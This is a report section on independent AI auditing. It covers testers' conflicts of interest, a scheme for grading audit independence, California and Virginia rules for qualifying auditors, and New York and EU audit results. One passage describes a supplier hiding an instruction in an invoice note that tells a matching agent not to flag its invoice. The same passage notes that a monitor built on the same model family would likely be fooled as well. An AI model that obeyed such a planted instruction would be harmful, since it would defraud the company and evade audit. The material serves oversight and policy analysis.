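| Ownership | The tester holds shares in the supplier | No interest that would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
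| Choice and payment | The supplier drops testers that find too much | Reasonable pay for the audit is allowed |
| Other business | The tester designed the refund cap it is testing | No evaluating your own work |
| Staff movement | The lead tester wants a job with the supplier | No job talks during the audit; a 12-month wait for some former employees of the client |
| Publication | The supplier hides a bad report | None; the report goes to the client |
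| Tools and models | The tester grades the agent with the supplier's own model | No specific rule |

Payment is the hardest of these to remove, because testers need an income and the company being tested is the obvious source. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study of the field for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology, calls an assessor "third-party" only if it has no contract with the company it assesses, so by this definition even an Illinois auditor is a second party.

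Another California law, SB 813, lets assessors accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess but bars fees that depend on the result, according to the final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). An assessor therefore can't earn a higher fee by passing an agent, but it may still hope that a pass will help it win the contract again next year. Anthropic has suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators. If developers paid into a common fund and someone else assigned the testers, a tester would have less reason to please any one developer.

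An auditor's other business with a client can matter more to it than the audit fee. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to listed companies they audit. AB 1405's restriction is narrower. An auditor may sell a client other services if those services wouldn't reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence and the auditor doesn't end up auditing its own work.

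The rule on staff movement became weaker as the bill progressed. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of completing an audit. The final text lets a tester apply for a job with the client immediately after finishing the audit. A long ban would have a real drawback in a field where many skilled people have worked for developers, but the prospect of a job could still lead a tester to soften a report.

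Even a tester with no financial ties to the client may be unable to warn anyone if the client controls publication. The assessors working inside Anthropic and OpenAI had to negotiate control over publication separately. Tools matter to independence as well as money. METR, one of these assessors, took no money from Anthropic but used its models free of charge.

### Grading independence

Auditors increasingly use AI to examine AI, which creates a kind of dependence that older codes of conduct weren't written to address. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading every audit from 0 to 3 on three scales. In the paper, "substrate" means the model, tools, filters and hosting that an AI system depends on.

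| Grade | Party: who is the auditor? | Substrate: what does its AI share with the system? | Evidence: who could have altered it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators | The same model and tools | The system itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Some tools, filters or hosting, with a different model version | The provider or operator, who control the logs |
| 2 | An outside firm that the client pays | At most a cloud host | Nobody, without detection, once the record is made |
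| 3 | A body that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No learned component | Nobody, without detection, even while the record is being made |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. The example is an agent that compares a company's purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts, and flags any that don't match. A dishonest supplier hides an instruction in a note, telling the agent not to flag the supplier's invoice.

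Suppose the company's internal audit team checks the agent with a second agent from the same model family, using ordinary logs. The audit scores 1 for party, 0 for substrate and 1 for evidence, so its overall grade is 0. The instruction that fooled the first agent will tend to fool the second, and an operator could rewrite the logs afterwards. Now suppose an outside firm repeats the matching with another vendor's model and a fixed program, using records that nobody can alter unnoticed. This audit scores 2 for party, 3 for substrate and 3 for evidence, so its overall grade is 2. It would reach 3 only if someone other than the company appointed and paid the firm.

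Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that the internal audit would find and report only 5.9% of the faults that leave a trace in ordinary logs. They assume that the second agent shares most of the first one's blind spots and therefore catches 9.9% of what the first one missed, and that the internal team reports 60% of what it catches. They didn't measure these inputs, and other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%.

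In the same calculation, an outside firm that uses the client's AI model family detects 8.9% of the hardest class of faults, while an internal team with different AI and secure records detects 51.6%. This overstates the difference, because the calculation assumes that human auditors can't find any faults themselves. For example, a person who submits a $201 claim to the refund agent can see whether it paid without using another AI model.

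There is better evidence that AI reviewers share mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families together gave about as much information as two independent votes. The correction for similar test cases described earlier puts the correlation between judges at about 0.44. Adding judges barely helps, so a fixed program or a human check is a better second opinion than a tenth AI judge.

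Counting only the lowest grade is easy to understand but hides differences, and Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish all three grades. They are also too generous to notified bodies, giving them the top grade for party even though a provider under the AI Act normally chooses its own notified body.

### Four ways to qualify a tester

An independent tester can still be incompetent. Governments and standards bodies use, or are considering, four ways of deciding who may do the work.

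| Route | Who decides | What the tester has to show | Can it work without this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 | Usually a national accreditation body | Competence and impartiality in certifying AI management systems | Usually |
| Registration under AB 1405 | California's Government Operations Agency | Its details, procedures and any credentials | Not for covered audits from 2029 |
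| Designation under SB 813 | The same agency | Expertise in assessing AI risk | Yes |
| Licensing, which Virginia is studying | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

### Accreditation

ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025 for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. Its contents list includes conflicts of interest, the technical competence of staff, and how long an audit should take. Audit length matters because a certifier can undercut its rivals by spending fewer days on each client.

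Accreditation bodies, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, assess the certifiers that assess companies. They also evaluate one another. Certifiers can issue certificates without being accredited, so a buyer should check whether an accredited body issued the certificate.

Even then, the buyer learns only that competent people examined how the supplier manages its AI. Testing laboratories are accredited under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17025, for particular kinds of test. A laboratory must show that its methods suit their purpose, estimate the uncertainty of its results and, where it can, monitor its performance against that of other laboratories.

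Those requirements would suit AI testing. A comparison between laboratories would expose differences like the fourfold one Wan and colleagues found between two automated graders. But improvised attacks are difficult to accredit because their value comes from trying something new each time. A laboratory could more easily seek accreditation for a fixed set of refund tests and the method it uses to grade them.

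### California's registry

AB 1405 requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an organisation needs to comply with state law. An auditor who checks a frontier developer's compliance with its safety framework would probably need to register, even if the developer hired the auditor voluntarily. Someone who tests the refund agent's $200 limit probably wouldn't, because no state law sets that limit.

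To register, an auditor supplies its business details, any accreditations, a description of its services in up to 500 words, and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of the auditor's methods. An audit team must collectively have the necessary skills, but the law doesn't require the agency to check this before it registers an auditor. The agency must also state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

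The law is better on what an auditor must disclose. The report to the client must list anything in scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in evidence or access. If the auditor never ran the model, an honest report should make that clear. The auditor must keep the supporting evidence for ten years and may not stop employees from reporting its misconduct to the state.

Licensed accountants count as meeting the law's independence rules if they follow their own profession's rules, including the code of conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. This avoids making them follow two similar codes, but the exemption also appears to cover any extra professional standards the agency adopts later. For example, if the agency required auditors of safety filters to have experience in attacking them, a red-teaming firm would have to comply, while an accounting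 firm could rely on its existing code instead.

The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. If an accountant breaks them, the agency refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy. Enforcement starts with complaints, and the law provides for no routine inspections. By contrast, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board regularly inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Satisfied clients seldom complain, so an AI auditor that approves everyone could go unnoticed for a long time.

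### How SB 813 changed

By March 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney had rewritten SB 813 as a plan for private certifiers of AI. The state attorney general would designate the certifiers, and a company whose AI was certified when it injured someone would have a defence against most lawsuits over the injury.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing that April, used an example to show how certification could shield companies from liability. A company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, deploys the cars anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the pedestrian's family could not recover damages from the company or the developer unless the misconduct was intentional. The analysis also warned that certifiers competing for customers would have a reason to lower their standards. Fathom, the organisation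 that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of organisations would qualify.

McNerney agreed to weaken the protection so that a certificate would create a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. A later version dropped the presumption and proposed a state commission on AI standards. By June 2026, the plan was for the commission's seven members to write minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for companies that wanted to exceed them. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about healthcare, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI.

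Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and its power to write standards. The governor signed the amended bill, and the law takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

The final text gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will designate independent verification organisations. Applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise and are free from the assessed company's control. It must also set procedures for suspending organisations that mislead it, hide conflicts of interest or have cybersecurity lapses. Designated organisations must report every year on their methods and on any funding changes that affect their independence.

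The law creates a qualification for testers but does not require developers to hire them. It expressly allows companies to develop, deploy and operate AI in California without an audit.

The definition of a covered audit also changed late. An earlier version described an audit of whether an AI system meets minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final version refers to internal controls, processes and systems, as AB 1405 does. Under that definition, an auditor could test a control or only examine the records about it.

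A weaker form of the liability shield remains. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's compliance with a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is much fairer to injured people than the original defence, but it could lead companies to buy audits mainly for use in court. Such companies may prefer auditors who ask few questions.

### Virginia's study

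As introduced, Virginia's HB 797 would have let verification organisations apply to the state's information technology agency for a licence, and would have created a board to advise on licensing and auditing them, according to VPAP (2026), a site that follows Virginia politics. Legislators replaced the licensing plan with a study before passing the bill, and the governor signed it in April, as Fathom (2026) announced.

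The Virginia General Assembly (2026) asks a legislative commission whether the state should develop a framework for such organisations and, if so, whether licensing is feasible. It also asks how people currently evaluate whether safeguards work. The commission's report was due on 1 November 2026, and the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. The Great American AI Act would create a federal licence, but it remains a draft.

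### Is it too early to require audits?

In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". They argued that it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for complex audits. A company forced to hire an auditor under those conditions might give its secrets to someone with no recognised qualification and receive a report that nobody can interpret.

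The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, raised a related objection to SB 813 the day after the August amendments. It argued that California should decide which uses of AI need outside verification before it chooses who may verify them. It also pointed out that the bill set no minimum experience for applicants and didn't require accreditation or independently validated methods. That criticism is fair, and the final law leaves the agency to fill the gaps.

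The two objections are difficult to satisfy together. If the state must have qualified auditors before it requires audits, and must require audits before it starts qualifying auditors, it can do neither. The Business Software Alliance would rely on international standards and accreditation, and on companies' own risk management and impact assessments. Those assessments may be useful, but outsiders would still have to trust the company's account of its own safeguards.

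The Assembly committee's analysis differed from the Chamber's letter. It inferred that the main obstacle to audit requirements was the absence of rules on who may conduct audits, what standards they must apply and how to hold them accountable. Several California bills had included an audit duty, but by July 2026 none had become law with that duty included. On this reading, the gaps in the profession are a reason to pass laws like AB 1405.

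Soder and Oueslati expect skilled assessors to appear in Europe only after a law creates work for them. Groves and colleagues found some support for this in interviews with 15 practitioners and experts, who overwhelmingly named regulation and market forces as the main drivers of a profession. Many of them stood to gain from more demand for their services, but the mechanism is plausible.

Demand can exist without a general AI law, however. Britain has no such law, yet Groves and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 companies there sell AI assurance goods or services, including about 80 specialists. "Virtually non-existent" is therefore an exaggeration, at least for Britain, although neither figure shows how many firms could run a competent attack on a model.

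A legal duty can also create the wrong kind of profession. Some interviewees thought that even an imperfect standard would help the field develop. Others feared that a poor one would turn audits into a formality and discredit auditors. That fear has some support in China, where agencies coach companies through chatbot tests. Firms will hire for the skills that the first legally required audits need, which may be only document review.

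### What a tester needs to know

The practitioners agreed that testers need technical skill and knowledge of law and risk management, but doubted that one person could master all three and preferred teams of specialists. The refund agent's testers have to attack the software, know which promises to customers are unlawful, and judge whether a repair will last. They also need to understand one another, which is harder to certify than any single skill.

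Interviewees agreed much less on who should award qualifications, and many thought their own organisation was best placed to do it. Several bodies already train AI auditors or people in related roles, including BABL AI, ForHumanity and the International Association of Privacy Professionals, but clients may struggle to tell which certificates are demanding. Experienced testers may not bother with certificates, in which case holding one could suggest that a tester is new to the work.

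Qualifications can also go out of date. One practitioner said that the methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models. Someone who qualified by testing chatbots for offensive answers might not know how to check whether an agent can issue five vouchers on one order. Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks for different specialisms, so that the retailer could at least see whether a tester had worked on agents before.

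The number of testers needed depends on whom the law covers. If the EU extended outside assessment to recruitment software, it would need enough assessors for a large and varied market. Illinois covers only a few very large developers, so a small number of strong teams could do the work. But an audit firm with so few possible clients depends heavily on each one, and a developer that dislikes a report can hire another firm the following year.

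## Have compulsory audits of algorithms worked so far?

Two compulsory audit regimes are old enough to have results, and neither has worked very well. New York City has required bias audits of certain hiring tools since July 2023, but few employers have published one, and many of the published audits reveal little about how the tool treats applicants. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. In the first round, auditors relied mostly on methods from financial auditing, which are poorly suited to algorithms that change constantly. Both laws have prompted some changes inside companies, but there is little evidence that either has reduced the harm it was meant to prevent.

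### What New York requires

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion in the city. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The law puts no duties on the vendors that build most of these tools, largely because the city has no power over software firms elsewhere.

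The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgment. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's score alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or letting it overrule other conclusions. An employer that interviews whoever scores highest therefore needs an audit, while one that uses the same software but tells recruiters to treat the score as one of several equal factors does not.

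The auditor can't work for the employer, have a material financial interest in the tool's use, or have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, according to JD Supra's *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date*.

The auditor's main task is a calculation set out in the final rule from DCWP (2023), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants that the tool moves forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose the recruitment tool from the earlier example screens 700 applicants from three racial groups:

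| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| B | 200 | 52 | 26% | 0.87 |
| C | 100 | 21 | 21% | 0.70 |

The auditor repeats the calculation for men and women and for each combination of sex and race, but may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

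American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a convention known as the four-fifths rule. Group C's ratio is below 0.8, which is a good reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the tool is biased. The groups may differ in their qualifications, and chance alone would produce a gap this large between groups A and C about 7% of the time. Local Law 144 doesn't require an investigation. It sets no minimum ratio, and the employer can keep using the tool after publishing the table.

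The New York audit measures how a system affected people, which the Illinois audit of AI developers doesn't have to do. It still falls slightly short of step 4 (outside testing) on the four-step scale, because the auditor can rely on records from the employer or vendor without ever running the tool. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules don't specify what access the auditor gets. The rules also don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

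### How many employers published an audit?

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits as a job applicant might. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The employers were chosen at random from a list consisting mainly of companies that had recently hired Cornell University graduates.

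After checks and follow-up emails to the employers, the team had found 18 audit reports (5% of employers) and 13 notices to candidates (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit.

Wright and colleagues list seven reasons why an audit might be missing, and several involve no breach of the law. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may have published the audit somewhere the students didn't look. Or it may have broken the law, by ignoring it or by keeping an unfavourable audit private. An outsider can't tell which of these happened, a situation the researchers call "null compliance", so these figures don't show how many employers broke the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

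Not publishing an audit may also be a rational choice. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost far more than the fine. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits the team found were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, without explaining why.

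### What the published audits measured

A later study found more audits and less favourable results. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although an industry report found that over 98% use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap doesn't measure non-compliance either.

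In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. An audit can contain dozens of ratios and counts towards that 53% if even one is low, so the figure conflicts less with the earlier nine in 386 than it seems to. Low ratios are also more likely to arise by chance in small groups.

Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change a group's selection rate. Suppose the tool selected *s* of a group's *a* known applicants, and *x* applicants are of unknown race. If all the unknown applicants might belong to the group, its true selection rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). For example, if 50 more people applied through the recruitment tool without stating their race, group B's selection rate could be anywhere from 20.8% to 40.8%,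 and its impact ratio, compared with group A's 30%, from 0.69 to 1.36.

On this assumption, 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. This is a worst case, because the unknown applicants won't all belong to one group. When the researchers instead assigned them to groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits had little connection with real hiring. An auditor may use invented "test data" if there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports did. In some of these, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which shows nothing about the tool. Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants. That employer could set a much higher pass mark than the others without changing the published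 ratio much.

The median rule has a similar flaw. If half of each group scored above the median, the ratio would be a perfect 1.0, even if nearly everyone in the top 5% came from one group. An employer that interviewed only the top 5% would have a serious disparity that the required calculation wouldn't show.

### What auditors found when they tried to do the work

*Auditing Work* (2024), a study led by Groves, draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts working under the law. Most of the auditors liked the law's aims but thought it ineffective. Interviewees who knew how the city had drafted the law said vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow the definition of a covered tool. In its summary of the research, the Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that the law "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer.

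Auditors often struggled to get data. The employer hires the auditor, but the vendor usually holds the records, and the law does not require it to release them. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. The same auditor said the city gave almost no guidance on sampling, so someone acting in bad faith could choose rows of data that gave excellent results.

Some practices were plainly bad. One client had no record of applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male and half female. Some auditors guessed race or sex from names, which the rules forbid. Some employers had another department do the audit and called it independent, although the final rule appears to bar the employer's own staff from doing it.

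### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department enforcing the law had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. City officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

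The city relied on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Even a working hotline might have uncovered few violations, because applicants rarely know how much weight an employer gave a tool's score.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. Demonstrations would be an improvement because officials could see how recruiters use a tool's score, and that use determines whether the law applies.

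Enforcement may now get tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Levine has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144, and it is unclear whether the city has fined anyone since.

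### Yearly audits of Europe's largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act sets its strictest rules for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires the companies that run them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers all of the company's main duties under the Act, including removing illegal content and explaining how it recommends videos.

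The EU's Digital Services Act avoids some of the problems with New York's audit law. The European Commission designates the platforms that must be audited, so a company can't quietly decide that the law doesn't apply to it. Auditors have a legal right of access to the platform's data and premises. The platform has to publish the audit report and send it to the Commission.

Auditors must reach their conclusions with "a reasonable level of assurance", the stronger of the two levels that accountants use, according to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024). Under a draft of the Commission's detailed rules, discussed in *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), auditors would have to consider three risks. In accounting terms, these are the risks that the service breaks the law in the first place, that the company's controls don't prevent it, and that the auditor doesn't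 notice.

Accounting firms did much of the first round of audits, and platforms published the reports in late 2024. EY audited Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, and KPMG audited TikTok. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025), a study of sampling in these audits, also lists first-round reports on services such as Google Maps, Snapchat and Pinterest.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how the audit reports on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok covered three subjects: how platforms explain recommendations and let users control them, whether they profile minors to target advertisements at them, and whether they use sensitive personal data to target advertisements. Auditors had interpreted the same duties differently and examined the platforms in very different technical depth. The researchers found no advanced methods in the reports that could assess how a complex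 algorithm behaves.

The first-round audits followed ISAE 3000, the general assurance standard described earlier. It allows the kinds of evidence accountants use to check internal controls, as well as code samples and confirmation from outsiders. Re-performing a control could amount to a technical test, but the standard comes from accounting, where a control that works today, such as an approval procedure, will probably work tomorrow. A recommendation algorithm, by contrast, responds to each user and may change every week.

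An auditor checking compliance with the ban on profiling minors for advertising could read the platform's policy, inspect the setting that turns profiling off for users under 18, and interview the engineer responsible. The auditor might then be confident that the setting exists without knowing which advertisements teenagers see. Solarova and colleagues propose simulating users instead. A tester might open accounts for several fictional 15-year-olds, use some to watch football videos and others to watch make-up tutorials, and compare the advertisements each account receives. If the football accounts get more football advertisements, something in the system is probably profiling them.

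The platform's own explanations can also mislead an auditor. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who checked only that users received an explanation would have approved these explanations.

Under the text reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), the auditor's overall opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Any opinion other than "positive" must come with recommendations and a timetable, and the platform then has a month to adopt a plan that either carries out the recommendations or justifies not doing so. One failed duty is enough to make the overall opinion negative, so a platform with one late report can get the same opinion as one that breaks a dozen rules. The number of negative opinions is therefore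 a poor guide to how platforms behave.

The Commission can use the audit reports in enforcement, but they contributed little to its first fine under the Act. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, after an investigation it had opened two years earlier, before any platform had published an audit. Audits may have helped in other cases. Solarova and colleagues studied only the first round, and later rounds may have been more thorough.

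### Why the results were weak

Narrow scope was a problem mainly in New York, where the audit covers race and sex but not age or disability. Widening the scope is not enough, because the European audits cover dozens of duties but had little technical depth. Later laws mostly cover different subjects rather than broader ones. The Illinois audit is limited to catastrophic risk, and the EU's AI Act covers many kinds of harm from recruitment software but lets the provider do its own assessment.

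Letting employers decide whether the law applied to them probably did the most damage in New York, because it made it impossible even to count violations. Legislators have largely learned from this. Illinois uses computing power and revenue to decide which developers need an audit, and the AI Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk regardless of how much weight an employer gives its score.

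Both regimes let the company choose and pay its auditor, which Ghanem and Al-Bander describe as the normal arrangement for third-party audits of algorithms. The best evidence that this arrangement matters comes from pollution control. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues let some factories keep choosing and paying their environmental auditors. For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of payment. California's new rules on auditors' independence restrict some conflicts of interest, but neither they nor the Illinois law stops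 a company from choosing its auditor.

The two regimes left different test criteria unspecified. New York prescribed a calculation but set no pass mark and few rules on data. The Digital Services Act left auditors to decide what evidence was enough. Solarova and colleagues reasonably warn that very rigid criteria would suit some platforms badly and become outdated, but a law could still require some test of behaviour without fixing every detail. China's chatbot standard specifies both test questions and pass marks. Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but nobody has yet written them for frontier AI.

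New York's audit law also attaches no direct consequence to a bad result. Illinois has taken a different approach. According to Cunningham and Witt (2026), changes to its Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026 ban the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice of its use. An applicant can therefore invoke the ban, though without a compulsory audit it may be hard to prove that an employer broke it.

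New York's enforcement was weak partly because employers didn't have to send their audits to anyone. Illinois will at least receive a copy of each developer's report, so officials can see who has failed to produce one. California's registry of AI auditors repeats New York's mistake by relying on complaints. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit in a public repository before they use a tool, which would let officials spot a missing audit in minutes.

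### Did the audits change anything inside companies?

The main evidence that compulsory audits have worked comes from the auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work*. Several said the New York law gave clients a reason to adopt wider practices, such as better data management and staff training in AI ethics. One said the audits led companies to describe their AI system in a single document, and another said this helped other staff see that they could have a say in how the company used AI. Some clients that had at first held back data gave full access once early results pointed to a problem.

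These accounts are plausible, but the auditors were also selling many of the extra services, and none of the examples shows that a tool became fairer. One interviewee defended the law as "the first pancake", which always turns out badly but improves the next ones. This view has some support. Lam and colleagues, in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), used their experience of New York audits to design a more demanding audit that adds governance and risk assessment to the required statistics. The law also made the results of more than a hundred audits public, and Gerchick and colleagues needed those results to show how much the missing data matters.

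Wright and colleagues found one clear change in practice. An employer told them that, to comply with the law, it had stopped using its automated tools for jobs in New York. If the tools were biased, applicants in the city were better off. The company kept using them elsewhere, where no audit was required.
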